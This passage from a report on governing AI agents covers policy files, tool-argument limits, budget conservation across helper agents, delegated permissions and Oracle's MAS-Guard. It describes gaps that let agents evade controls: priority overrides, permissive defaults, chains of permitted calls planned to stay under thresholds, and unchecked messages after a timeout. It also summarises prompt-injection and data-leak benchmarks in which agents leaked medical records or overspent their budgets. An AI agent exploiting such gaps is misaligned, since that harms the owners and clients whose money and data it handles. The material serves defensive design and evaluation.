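A tool must be on both approved lists to stay available, but being on either blocked list is enough to ban it. The lower call limit applies. Combining the two approved lists would give the team `export_data`, which the company never approved, and adding the call limits together would raise the limit to 90. Combining lists would work for blocked tools and required approvals, because longer lists there mean more restrictions.

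The code has a serious flaw when the approved lists have no tools in common. If the company approves only `search_web` and the team approves only `read_invoice`, the combined list is empty, and the code allows every unblocked tool. If the individual agent has a third policy, its approved list is the only one that applies. To fix this, the code needs different values for "no list" and "a list with no tools". A good test is to combine two lists that don't overlap and confirm that the agent can't call any tool.

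Microsoft's full toolkit has four ways to settle conflicts between rules. Suppose the company denies `export_data` with priority 100 and the team allows it with priority 200:

| Method | Which rule wins | Can the team export data? |
|---|---|---|
| `deny_overrides` | Any refusal | No |
| `allow_overrides` | Any permission | Yes |
| `priority_first_match` (default) | The highest priority number | Yes |
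| `most_specific_wins` | The rule with the narrower scope | Yes |

Only `deny_overrides` preserves the company's ban, and it isn't the default. When a builder loads policies from several folders, the engine likewise sorts all the rules by priority, so a team that can edit its own file can overrule the company by giving its rule a higher priority number. Microsoft's tutorial calls `deny_overrides` the safest choice for most large organisations. `most_specific_wins` is reasonable for preferences, such as a team's own limit on request length, but a poor choice for prohibitions.

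An approved-tools list also needs "deny" as its default action, which applies when no rule matches. The tutorial's sample production policy, called "strict", has that default, but its last rule matches every tool with a name and has the action `audit`, which permits a call and logs it. By the tutorial's description of how rules work, the policy would therefore block two tools by name and permit nearly all others, including an unlisted tool such as `delete_record`, if the call met the limits on length, number of calls and confidence. The builder could fix this by replacing the `audit` rule with one that allows only the listed tools.

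Microsoft provides a check that can run automatically before anyone commits a change to a policy file. It looks for missing fields, invalid operators and structural mistakes, but only in files with "polic" in their names, so it would skip `tool-limits.yaml`. As with GitAgent's validator, each change also needs trial calls to an approved tool, a blocked tool and a tool that the file doesn't mention.

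### When a tool's name is too broad

An approved-tools list treats all uses of a tool alike. A billing assistant with `send_email` on its list can remind a client about a $300 invoice, but it can also send the studio's entire client list to a competitor. Microsoft likewise notes that an agent's permission to post a meeting summary to Slack becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document or the channel includes outsiders.

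One solution is to check what the agent puts into the tool. The worked example for ACS is an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. Its rule reads the address in each request and refuses external ones. The billing assistant has to write to clients, so it needs different limits:

| Limit on | Possible rule | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The address must match the client's address on the invoice | The email contains another client's details |
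| Amount | A refund may not exceed $50 | The assistant gives several $50 refunds |
| Data | No confidential material in an email | Somebody forgot to mark a file as confidential |

A rule that only tests whether an address contains "@studio.example" will also accept "sam@studio.example.net", which could belong to anyone. The rule should check that everything after the @ sign is exactly "studio.example".

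Amounts are easier. The toolkit's YAML could express the $150 ceiling on the supplies assistant's orders like this:

```yaml
- name: order-ceiling
  condition:
    field: order_total_usd
    operator: gt
    value: 150
  action: deny
  priority: 100
```

The operator `gt` means "greater than", so an order of exactly $150 passes. The application has to supply `order_total_usd`, with tax and delivery included.

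Limits on data need the most work. In ACS, the application tracks where information came from and passes its labels to the policy engine, while the policy file gives each tool a clearance. A rule can then block confidential text from being sent through a tool with only an "internal" clearance. The engine doesn't label the data itself, so somebody has to label the studio's files and keep the labels attached as the agent summarises or combines them.

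For a small business, narrowing a tool is often simpler than writing a more sophisticated rule. Dana could replace `send_email` with `send_reminder`, which takes only an invoice number. The program would look up the client's address and fill in a standard message, so the model could not choose the recipient or the text. The reminders would be less personal, but few clients expect an invoice reminder to be personal.

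Permissions can also be temporary. In October 2026, Microsoft announced Dynamic Permissions, which is part of its commercial security products rather than the toolkit. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026), it gives an agent only the access an approved task needs and removes that access when the task ends. An assistant that sends reminders on the first of the month would have no email access on the 15th.

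### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

Even narrow rules leave the gap that Kaptein and colleagues point out, where each call is permitted but the sequence does harm. An approved-tools list takes into account only which agent is acting and which tool it wants. Here is how the billing assistant could leak one client's information to another:

| Proposed call | Approved-tools list | Rule that considers earlier calls |
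|---|---|---|
| `read_invoice` for client A | Allows it | Allows it |
| `read_client_file` for client B | Allows it | Allows it and records that the session now contains confidential data |
| `send_email` to client A | Allows it | Holds it for approval |

The limit on recipients wouldn't help, because client A should receive a reminder about its own invoice. The problem is what the assistant read just before writing the reminder.

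Sometimes the sequence involves two agents. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisory work separate from its trading. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks a trading agent for help. Both stay within their permissions, but the reply may combine information that the bank must keep separate. Only a record covering both agents would reveal this.

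Their remedy is a policy engine outside the agents that evaluates each proposed action in light of all the steps before it. For most rules, the engine only needs to track a few facts, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read, the number of steps it has taken and whether a person has approved anything. The engine then allows the action, pauses it for a hint or an approval, or blocks it and ends the task.

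Each rule gives the proposed action a score from 0 to 1, which is meant to be the probability of a violation. In one of their rules, the score for sending data outside the company is the highest sensitivity level the agent has encountered divided by the maximum level. If the assistant has read a file at level 3 on a scale that goes up to 4, the score is 0.75. The engine combines the scores of all the rules, p₁ to pₙ, into one:

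v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The combined score is the probability that the action breaks at least one rule, provided the rules are independent. If a company has many rules, this score can be high even for a harmless action. For example, if ten rules each give a harmless email a score of 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, and an engine that blocks anything above 0.5 would stop the email. Rules that describe the same problem in different words make this worse, because the formula counts the problem twice.

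Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and several others. Someone has to label the data. If many agents work at once, the shared record may be slightly out of date, and a violation may go undetected. The log of everything the agents did will contain confidential information, so it needs protection too. The scores also aren't yet real probabilities, because calibrating them would take a large collection of agent sessions in which people had marked the violations. Until the scores are calibrated, companies will largely be guessing when they choose thresholds.

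A strict rule also makes the agent less useful. Once the billing assistant has opened a confidential file, the rule will hold every email it writes for the rest of the session for Dana's approval. She might read the first few carefully and then start clicking "yes" without reading. Starting a new session for each client would avoid most of these interruptions and also keep client B's details away from client A. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule in a mode that only logs its decisions before letting it block anything, which would show Dana how many emails it would have stopped.

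The logic is sound, but Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments, so how well the remedy works in practice is unknown. They assume that agents won't deliberately plan a series of low-scoring steps to get around the rules, and they call that assumption fragile. Two of the three work for Kyvvu, a company building such an engine.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit doesn't connect a series of individually allowed actions that together do harm. ACS partly addresses this, because the application can include earlier tool calls and data labels in the facts it sends for each check. A builder could therefore write the rule in the right-hand column of the table above. But the ACS engine stores nothing between checks, so the application has to keep an accurate history. The builder also has to anticipate the dangerous sequence.

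### What Microsoft has measured

All available measurements of the toolkit come from Microsoft. *Securing MCP* describes a test with 45 hostile prompts and 15 legitimate ones. With safety rules only in the agent's prompt, the violation rate was 26.67%. Microsoft describes this as more than one in four hostile prompts, which would be 12 of the 45. The project's front page, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, gives a rate of 0.00% with the toolkit in place.

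The first figure is believable. It is higher than the 13–15% that Shang and colleagues measured for rules in a prompt, but the two tests used different attacks. The zero mainly confirms that the checks run, because a program that refuses every forbidden call should score zero on a test made up of calls its rules forbid. It doesn't show that a company's own rules would cover the harm it cares about, and a program that refused everything would also score zero. A more useful test would have outsiders attack policies written by ordinary builders and count how many legitimate tasks the agent still completed.

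The speed figures are easier to accept. Microsoft (2026) reports that checking one rule takes about 0.012 milliseconds and checking 100 rules takes about 0.029. It ran these tests on a development workstation in March, using version 2.1.0, so the exact numbers are out of date. Still, a model usually takes seconds to choose its next action, so even a check a hundred times slower would be hard to notice. The figures cover only the rule checks. Asking a second model to look for confidential text would add much more time, and an email that needs Dana's approval might not go out until Monday.

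## Budgets that agents pass to one another: Sovereign OS and Agent Contracts

An agent's approved tools may include one that starts another agent, which needs its own money and permissions. Sovereign OS pays for all its agents' work from one account, while Agent Contracts makes each agent divide its own budget among the agents it starts.

Sovereign OS runs a small business of agents from a single YAML file. *Sovereign-OS* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "CEO" that plans the tasks, a "CFO" that approves their cost, workers that carry them out and an "Auditor" that scores the results. The CFO approves costs with ordinary code, so a model can't get a purchase approved by arguing for it.

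### A business in one file

Suppose Dana's studio started selling product descriptions at $5 each. Its charter might look like this:

```yaml
mission: "Write product descriptions for the studio's clients"
core_competencies:
  - name: description_writing
    description: "Describe a product in 80 words"
    priority: 8
fiscal_boundaries:
  daily_burn_max_usd: 6.00
  max_budget_usd: 200.00
  currency: USD
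  min_job_margin_ratio: 0.35
success_kpis:
  - name: description_quality
    metric: quality_score
    target_value: 0.80
    unit: score
    verification_prompt: "Score accuracy and clarity from 0 to 1."
```

| Block | What it sets | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| `mission` | The purpose, in plain words | No check |
| `core_competencies` | The kinds of work on offer, with priorities from 1 to 10 | The CEO matches each task to one of them |
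| `fiscal_boundaries` | Spending limits and the lowest acceptable profit margin | Code, before a task starts |
| `success_kpis` | Quality measures, each with a question for a judge | A second model, after the task |

The program rejects a file that contains an unknown field. This catches a misspelt spending-limit field, but it also means that an owner's name or a review date can only go in a comment, as in GitHub's policy format.

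Yuan's post announcing the project, *I built a constitution for AI agents*, lists authorised capabilities among the charter's contents. The charter in the paper has no block for them, and the program's code sets the rules on who may run commands or move money. The post also uses different names for the spending limits, so a builder should copy field names from the installed version.

Before a task starts, the CFO makes three checks:

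- **Balance:** the money left after the task must not fall below a minimum reserve.
- **Daily cap:** today's spending plus the new task must stay within `daily_burn_max_usd`.
- **Profit:** the cost of a job may not exceed its revenue × (1 − the minimum margin). For a $5 description, that is 5 × 0.65, or $3.25.

If any check fails, the work stops before the model uses any tokens, whereas Paperclip records a run's cost only afterwards. But the CFO relies on an estimate, and the program has a penalty for agents that go over budget, so overruns evidently happen. In the simplified code that Yuan and colleagues print, approval also doesn't reserve any money, so two $4 tasks that arrive together could both pass a $6 daily cap.

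Permissions depend on a trust score from 0 to 100, and a new agent starts at 50. Reading files requires a score of at least 10, writing them 40, contacting outside services 50, running system commands 60 and moving money through Stripe 80. A passed audit adds 5 points and a failed one removes 15, so an agent must pass more than three audits in four for its score to rise over time. A new agent could unlock payments by passing six audits in a row on product descriptions, even though writing well is poor evidence of handling money well.

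The Auditor also passes any score of 0.50 or more, although the studio's charter sets a target of 0.80. A description that scored 0.60 would miss that target and still earn its writer 5 points.

Yuan and colleagues tested the spending checks on 30 invented cases that should be rejected, and the checks rejected all 30. As with Microsoft's zero, this mainly confirms that the checks run. In 200 trial missions, the program made the right permission decision 94% of the time. The errors occurred when an agent's score was exactly on a threshold and its latest audit result was still missing, so an agent with 80 points might be able to move money just after failing a job.

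Sovereign OS is best treated as a research demonstration. It has an MIT licence and a working connection to Stripe, but neither the paper nor Yuan's post names a business that depends on it. A third-party directory, MeshKore's *Sovereign-OS* (2026), listed 96 GitHub stars in May and no activity since 11 March. The charter file is a useful model, especially the profit check, but a company shouldn't give the program access to its bank account.

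### Why separate limits don't add up to one limit

A $100 limit on an agent doesn't cap total spending if the agent can hire helpers that each get a new budget. If it hires three helpers with $100 each, the group can spend $400 while every agent stays within its own limit. If each helper hires three more on the same terms, 13 agents can spend $1,300. Paperclip has a small version of this problem when a chief executive agent hires a second engineer with a new budget.

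Sovereign OS charges every task to one ledger, so adding workers doesn't increase the budget. But with a shared budget, one wasteful worker can use up the day's allowance for all of them. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) instead gives each agent its own share, deducted from the budget of the agent that hired it.

Their contract covers one job and ends with it, so it is closer to a task specification than to a standing charter. They write it as C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). Here is what each symbol means, with an invented example of a helper that compares suppliers:

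| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The input the agent accepts | A list of up to 20 products |
| O | The form and minimum quality of the output | A table with a price and a source for each product |
| S | The skills and tools it may use | Web search; reading the stock list |
| R | The resources it may use up | $2, 40,000 tokens and 6 searches |
| T | The start time and maximum duration | 9 a.m., for up to 20 minutes |
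| Φ (phi) | The conditions for success, each with a weight | All products covered (0.5); prices from this month (0.3); delivery costs included (0.2) |
| Ψ (psi) | Events that end the contract in any case | A resource runs out, time runs out, or Dana cancels |

I and R are separate because a small input can still take a lot of work. The helper might visit 50 websites to answer a one-line question.

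The job succeeds if the weights of the conditions it meets add up to at least a threshold, θ (theta). With θ at 0.8, the job could still succeed if the supplier table left out delivery costs, but not if it used old prices. If all the weights add up to 1, any condition the owner considers essential needs a weight greater than 1 − θ.

A contract starts as a draft, becomes active and ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired or cancelled. The final state is useful for reviews, because ten expired contracts suggest a different problem from ten that ran out of money.

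### The conservation rule, in dollars

If an agent has a budget B and gives its helpers budgets b₁ to bₙ, then

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

The rule applies to each resource separately, so an agent can't trade unused searches for extra tokens. Ye and Tan recommend reserving some of the budget, typically 10–15%, for coordination and surprises. The rest can be divided equally, by each task's expected difficulty, or according to the helpers' requests. When a helper finishes, its unspent budget returns to the pool.

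Suppose a coordinator has $100 for a market report. It keeps $10 and divides the other $90 among a researcher, an analyst and a writer. The researcher gets $50, keeps $6 and hires two searchers at $22 each.

| Agent | Receives | Hands down | Spends itself | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | $100 | $90 | $4 | $11 |
| Researcher | $50 | $44 | $5 | $9 |
| Searcher A | $22 | – | $14 | $8 |
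| Searcher B | $22 | – | $22 | $0 |
| Analyst | $30, then $6 more | – | $36 | $0 |
| Writer | $10 | – | $8 | $2 |

Searcher A returns $8 to the researcher, which adds the $1 left in its own reserve and passes $9 up to the coordinator. With the $6 left in its own reserve, the coordinator has $15. It can give the analyst the extra $6 it needs and still have $9, or $11 with the writer's $2. The six agents spend $89 in total and $11 comes back, which accounts for the full $100. The searchers' $44 was already part of the researcher's $50, so the coordinator doesn't count it again.

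Simple coding mistakes can break the rule. *Concordat* (2026), which describes another free program for agents, reports that an early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $100 that gave a helper −$50 would have ended up with $150. *L3M* (2026) describes a program that refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining budget. Tests of such a check should include a negative amount, a zero and a loan of one cent more than the remaining budget.

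### What happened to cost and quality

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, which are now well behind the newest models.

The largest reduction in token use came in a test on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code and a reviewer agent tested it, repeating this until the reviewer approved the code or they ran out of rounds. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens, up to three rounds and regular updates on what remained. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, but the success rate also fell, from 60.0% (42 problems) to 52.9% (37 problems).

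That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to show that quality was unharmed. With the contract, agents still used far fewer tokens for each problem solved, about 6,500 instead of 57,700. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the token budget, because Ye and Tan also halved the number of rounds and told the agents how much of their budget was left. Average use was so far below the 50,000-token cap that it probably mattered only in a few runaway cases.

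In the next experiment, three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a reporter) wrote on 50 topics with a joint budget of 100,000 tokens. Their shares never added up to more than that budget. Quality varied less than in the runs without contracts, mostly because one of those runs failed badly. The program stopped one agent with a contract, but only after it had used 56,000 tokens, 40% over its limit of 40,000. Ye and Tan count this as a success for enforcement.

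The clearest evidence on tight limits comes from 50 logic puzzles under three settings. The last column below is based on the assumption that puzzles that ran out of time counted as unsolved.

| Setting | Reasoning effort | Time limit | Solved | Out of time | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None | 30 seconds | 35 | 13 | 2 |
| Economical | Low | 60 seconds | 38 | 7 | 5 |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 seconds | 43 | 5 | 2 |

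The urgent setting solved eight fewer puzzles than the balanced one and ran out of time on eight more, so the deadline seems to explain the whole gap. Ye and Tan instead present the result as a trade-off between quality and resources. An owner whose agent fails under a tight contract should check which limit it hit before paying for more reasoning.

The last experiment used 24 crisis-communication tasks. Agents with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds used 23% fewer tokens, with no significant loss of quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

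The software is free to download. PyPI's *Agent Contracts*, the package's page in the main library of Python software, describes it as production-ready and shows how to cap tokens, dollars and the use of each tool. DepScope's *ai-agent-contracts*, a page on a site that rates packages, showed 193 weekly downloads in April 2026, so few people seem to use it. The licence is listed as CC BY 4.0 on PyPI but Apache 2.0 on DepScope, so a company should read the licence file before adapting the code.

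### How a correctly divided budget can still run over

A program can measure what a model call has used only after the call ends, so it can't stop a call halfway for using too much. The agent that used 56,000 tokens is an example of this limit, which Ye and Tan acknowledge and which also applies to Paperclip's caps.

One remedy is to reserve the most that a call could cost before making it, then release whatever the call didn't use. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) presents a library that does this. Its default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost, which can force an agent to stop early. For example, an agent with $10 that reserves $5 for each $1 call will have to stop after six calls, with $4 unspent. Better estimates leave less money unused, but some take a second or more per call. The method is also weaker for models that reason at length before answering, because providers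 bill for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output may not cover.

Helpers that share a budget can also overspend by acting at the same time. If three helpers check the balance together when $10 is left, each sees $10. If each then makes a $6 call, the group spends $18. Khan reproduced this kind of race 30 times, and the group overspent every time. The group never overspent in 30 runs with a lock, which lets only one helper at a time check the balance and deduct from it.

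Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from 21 agent projects. The problem recurs across these projects, but the cases can't show how common it is because Khan chose the projects partly for signs of overspending. In a test with a tight cap, Khan's library, Agent Contracts, and a short Python counter worked equally well, so an owner with a single agent probably needs only the counter.

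Refunds are harder to get right. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe how one can break a budget that was divided correctly. In dollars, their example goes like this:

1. A coordinator has $20 and gives workers A and B $10 each. B spends its $10.
2. A sends a $10 payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator assumes that the payment failed, takes back A's $10 and gives it to B.
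4. B spends it. Then A's original payment goes through, and the total is $30.

Zhu and Wang treat the money as spent until the payment service confirms that nothing happened. As a result, $10 may be stuck for hours, or permanently if the service never answers. That is usually better than paying twice. Most small companies can follow the rule without their software, which Zhu and Wang have tested only in simulations and on local machines.

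An error in the plan itself is easier to catch. *Agent Contracts* lets the coordinator divide the money as work proceeds. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) instead describes a program that adds up all the budgets in the plan before making any model call. This works only if the plan lists every helper in advance.

### Passing on permissions

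Permissions need a different rule from budgets because using a permission doesn't use it up. Two helpers can both have permission to read the price list, but they can't both spend the same $10. So an agent has to divide its money among its helpers, but it can give each of them any permission it has itself. For money, it isn't enough that each helper's limit is lower than the parent agent's, since three helpers with $99 limits could together spend $297 when the parent's limit is $100.

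*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design that puts both kinds of limit in one record. The record caps computing cost, handovers, data sensitivity and irreversible actions, among other things, and no cap can rise when one agent passes work to another.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, work out the permission side in more detail. The two Huawei researchers distinguish six types of delegation, which can be combined. The examples here are from Dana's studio:

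| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Full | The helper may do anything Dana may do |
| Scoped | It may read invoices but not client files |
| Conditional | It may act only from the studio's network |
| Depth-bounded | It may pass the work on once |
| Temporal | Its permission ends at 5 p.m. |
| Group | Dana and Sam must both agree |

Full delegation is the one to avoid, since it makes the agent as powerful as its owner.

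When an agent asks to open a file, Ibrahim and Li's program checks that a chain of delegations connects the agent to a person who may open that file, and that the agent has an active session in the part of the company where the file belongs. In their example, Bob gives an agent one hour of access for work in the engineering department. The agent can read a design document in Bob's folder, but it loses access as soon as the hour ends or someone closes its session. The company's existing rules for people do not change.

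The published rules seem to have a gap when one agent works for several people. They require the agent to have a valid chain and a session, but don't require both to belong to the same job. An agent that Bob has authorised might therefore open his folder while working for Carol, who isn't allowed to see it. Giving the agent a separate identity for each person would prevent this.

### Failure at the moment of action

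The Decentralized Identity Foundation, a membership organisation that develops identity standards, is drafting three reports on delegated authority. According to its *Trusted AI Agents* page, a task force on the subject meets weekly. The drafts contain no experiments, and two still have "add text here" in place of an abstract, but their analysis is useful for anyone writing a charter.

Bucci, Caballero and Karp argue in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that delegation fails when an agent acts, not when someone grants the permission. Suppose Dana lets a helper order supplies for a trade fair, and the organisers cancel the fair. The helper's login still works and every check passes, so the supplies still arrive. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution". An expiry date limits the damage, but preventing it requires someone to withdraw the permission when its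 purpose ends, and a program to check that the permission still exists before each order.

Even that check can come too late, because a person may withdraw a permission while the agent is using it, as Bucci and Lu point out in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*. They want companies to decide in advance whether the agent may finish an action already under way.

A charter might ban agents from passing on their permissions. The third draft of *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, calls such bans counterproductive because people and agents get around them by sharing a password or making requests on someone else's behalf. Either way, the records no longer show who was responsible. This is a good argument against a blanket ban, and it also applies to Ibrahim and Li's limits on depth. It is weaker for Dana's supplies assistant, which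 never sees the card details and so can't share them. But the assistant could still place an order for another agent, so `place_order` should record who asked.

If Dana let the assistant hire helpers, she could add this to its charter:

> The assistant may have up to three helpers at a time, and their budgets come out of its own. No helper may use a tool or vendor that the assistant may not use, and each helper loses its access when its task ends. Money for an unconfirmed purchase stays reserved until the vendor or card provider confirms that the purchase failed.

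A program can check every sentence of this, but only if starting a helper goes through that program, as purchases go through `place_order`.

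## Agent Charters tested against attacks: MAS-Guard

A helper agent can stay within its budget and permissions and still do harm by sending other agents a client's records or an instruction planted by an attacker. *MAS-Guard*, an October 2026 paper by researchers at Oracle AI, describes an Agent Charter for controlling these messages. The charter is a reusable contract for one role, and software outside the agents checks messages against it. Oracle tested the system on 6,615 attacks, far more than Microsoft used to test its toolkit or Yuan and colleagues used to test Sovereign OS.

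### A charter for a notification agent

One sample charter in the paper is for an agent that sends notifications, such as an email with the results of a database search. This version keeps the paper's fields but shortens the descriptions:

```yaml
charter_id: notification_agent_charter
objective:
  title: Notification agent
  description: Send what an authorised user asked for, to the person that user named.
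input_contract:
  accepted_types: [application/json, text/plain]
  topic_policy:
    mode: denylist
    prohibited_content_topics:
      - topic_id: wrong_recipient
        title: Unapproved recipient
        description: A notification for anyone the task does not name.
      - topic_id: excess_data
        title: More data than needed
        description: Private details that the notification can do without.
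output_contract:
  # the same limits on recipients and data
features:
  in_scope: [internet_access]
  out_of_scope: [code_execution, computer_access, persistent_memory,
                 message_broadcast, human_interface, stateless_sandbox]
```

The input rules apply to messages the agent receives, and the output rules to those it sends. Both can limit the format, ban any of 11 kinds of risky content, including passwords, health data and web addresses, and restrict topics, which the author describes in ordinary sentences. In `denylist` mode, a message may cover anything except the listed topics. In `allowlist` mode, it must match at least one accepted topic, which suits an agent with a narrow job because the author doesn't have to foresee every danger.

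The features are seven broad capabilities. This agent may use the internet, but it may not run code or keep a memory between tasks. None of the seven covers payments, and the format has no field for an owner, a budget or a review date. Dana could use a charter like this to govern what her billing assistant says to other agents, but she would need a fuller one for everything else.

### From the charter to a running agent

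A second file, the Control Plane configuration, links each running agent to a charter, which several agents with the same role can share. The file also lists which agents may message which others. Before the agents start, the software checks that every linked charter exists and that no message route leads to an unknown agent.

In one of Oracle's tests, a coordinating agent asks the notification agent to email five department names to an internal audit address. The software looks up both agents and checks that the route between them is open. It then compares the message with the coordinator's output rules and the notification agent's input rules. Some of these checks are fixed code and others need a model's judgement:

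| Check | What decides | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Fixed code | The database tries to contact the email service directly |
| Format | Fixed code | An image arrives where the charter accepts only text |
| Features | Fixed code, using signals from the agent software | An agent tries to message all the others at once |
| Risky content | A pattern scanner or a trained classifier | A message contains a password |
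| Topics | A model that reads the message | An email includes salaries that nobody asked for |

There are four possible outcomes. "Allow" lets the message through, "reflect" sends the agent feedback so it can try again, "confirm" requires approval, and "block" stops the message. If the checks disagree, the strictest outcome applies. The audit email passed every check because the user had asked for those names and given that address. A rival defence blocked the message that carried the names, so the notification agent sent an email saying the data wasn't available.

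The recipient rule doesn't really need a model, because ordinary code can check every time whether an address appears in the user's request. A narrow tool like Dana's `send_reminder` makes even that check unnecessary. A model is more useful for the rule on excess data, because the right amount of data depends on the task.

If the configuration sets a deadline for checks, any message still waiting when it expires goes through unchecked. The deadline was 45 seconds in most of the experiments. GitAgent's spending hook and Microsoft's policy engine refuse the action instead. Leaving the deadline unset keeps messages from going through unchecked this way, but a stuck check could then hold up the work.

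MAS-Guard also has a local guard layer, A-Guard, that doesn't use charters. It looks for hostile instructions in users' requests and in tool results. It also checks whether a proposed tool call fits the user's task, unless the builder has marked the tool as read-only.

### Six benchmarks and eight rivals

Four of the six benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) involve groups of agents. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one compromised agent can mislead the rest. In its tests, the same attack succeeded almost every time with one set of roles and mostly failed with another, even though the agents were connected in the same way.

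*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists the private details each task requires and counts disclosure of any others as a leak. It describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then produced a harmless appointment confirmation. In the paper's multi-agent tests, private data leaked between agents in 68.8% of runs but reached the final answer in 27.2%. A company that checks only final answers would miss most of these leaks.

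*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers five fields, including education and finance, and its attacks include false claims of authority. The last multi-agent benchmark, OmniLeak, has a database agent and a notification agent. Oracle reconstructed it because its creators hadn't released their code or data. The other two benchmarks test single agents. OverThink plants irrelevant puzzles in documents to make a model waste computation, and ASB's attacks aim to make an agent call an attacker's tool.

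The attack success rate is broadly the share of attacks that achieve their aim, but the aim varies. On AgentLeak, an attack succeeds if private data appears in any of four monitored places. On OverThink, it succeeds if the model uses at least twice as many reasoning tokens as usual and at least 256 more. The overall rate weights every case equally, so an attack that wastes reasoning tokens counts as much as one that leaks a medical record.

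Utility is the agents' performance on 1,850 harmless tasks, such as the share of questions they answer correctly. Oracle's standard is that a defence shouldn't push utility below the margin of error for unguarded agents. MAS-Guard met it with all three models:

| Agent model | Attack success, unguarded | Attack success, MAS-Guard | Utility, unguarded | Utility, MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
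| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 58.4% |

The guard reduces attacks substantially and utility only slightly. But the agents did poorly on the harmless tasks even without the guard, and it can't spoil a task that an agent would have failed anyway. More capable agents might lose more to mistaken blocks.

Oracle also didn't measure how much legitimate work the agents finish under attack. In one ASB case, a user's request for a research summary had a hostile instruction attached. MAS-Guard blocked the whole request, so the attack failed but the user got no summary.

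The eight other defenses range from Sandwich, which adds a reminder of the task after untrusted text, to AgentDoG, a trained model that evaluates the agent's whole sequence of actions. None had a lower overall attack rate than MAS-Guard. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the closest was FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the planning model and gives it only a reference to the text. FIDES had an attack rate of 8.2%, but its utility fell to 43.3%.

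On two of the multi-agent benchmarks, however, FIDES blocked attacks much better than MAS-Guard. Attack success was 1.2% on ACIArena, compared with 11.0% for MAS-Guard, and zero on AgentLeak, compared with 5.0%. FIDES also met the utility standard on both. A company mainly worried about one agent misleading another should consider isolating untrusted text as well as writing charters. The drawback of FIDES was clearest on OverThink, where the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.3% to 49.1%.

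Another rival, ACI-Sentinel, did well in its creators' tests but not in Oracle's. An and colleagues designed it to remove everything the task doesn't need from a message. In their tests, it cut the rate of one kind of attack on a team of coding agents from 79% to zero. In Oracle's tests with GPT-5.6 Terra, the overall attack rate was 27.8% with ACI-Sentinel and 27.1% with no defence. Oracle wrote its own version and used different models, which may explain the gap. Any such defence, including MAS-Guard, could do just as badly when others test it, and so far only MAS-Guard's creators have reported results for it.

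### How much the charters contributed

Oracle also tested GPT-5.6 Terra with different parts of MAS-Guard turned on and off. With A-Guard off and all the charter and route checks on, the overall attack success rate fell only from 27.1% to 22.0%. With just the fixed checks on, it was 26.4%. A-Guard alone reduced it to 7.8%, so the charters seem to add little.

That impression is misleading, because more than half of the attacks were on single agents. OverThink alone accounts for over a third of the total, and Oracle gave its agent a charter with no restrictions. Separating the two kinds of benchmark, and weighting each by its number of attacks, gives a very different result:

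| Protection | Attack success, groups of agents | Attack success, single agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Charter and route checks only | 5.1% | 36.2% |
| A-Guard only | 10.8% | 5.3% |
| Both | 5.0% | 4.7% |

The charters provide nearly all of the protection when agents work in groups but very little when an agent works alone, so Dana's supplies assistant would benefit more from a guard on its inputs and tool calls.

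Most of the charters' effect comes from the topic rules. On AgentLeak, the full set of charter and route checks reduced leaks from 23.1% to 5.0% without A-Guard. The topic rules alone reduced them to 5.7%, and the fixed checks alone to 22.8%.

The AgentLeak result needs a large caveat because Oracle's program filled in the charter for every test case from the benchmark's own lists of permitted and forbidden details, which also determine what counts as a leak. The test shows that a model can enforce a complete list fairly well, but a real owner has to write that list and may forget something. The ACIArena charters were also tailored to the test, since they ban the benchmark's invented identity and passwords, while owners rarely know in advance what an attacker will want.

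There is less evidence for the notification charter. On OmniLeak, GPT-5.6 Terra exposed almost nothing even without a guard. Grok-4.3's exposure score fell from 16.3% to 0.1% with the full system, but Oracle didn't test the parts separately on Grok, so it's unknown how much the charter contributed. Sandwich's simple reminder reduced the score to 0.4%.

The experiment also can't show how much better enforcing a charter works than telling agents to follow it, because none of the eight rivals gives the agents their charters to read. In the tests by Shang and colleagues, putting the rules in the agent's prompt removed most of the breaches, and a separate guard did somewhat better. The same might be true of Oracle's charters. Until someone tests this, an easy precaution is to enforce the charter and also put its relevant parts in the agent's prompt.

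### What charters catch and miss

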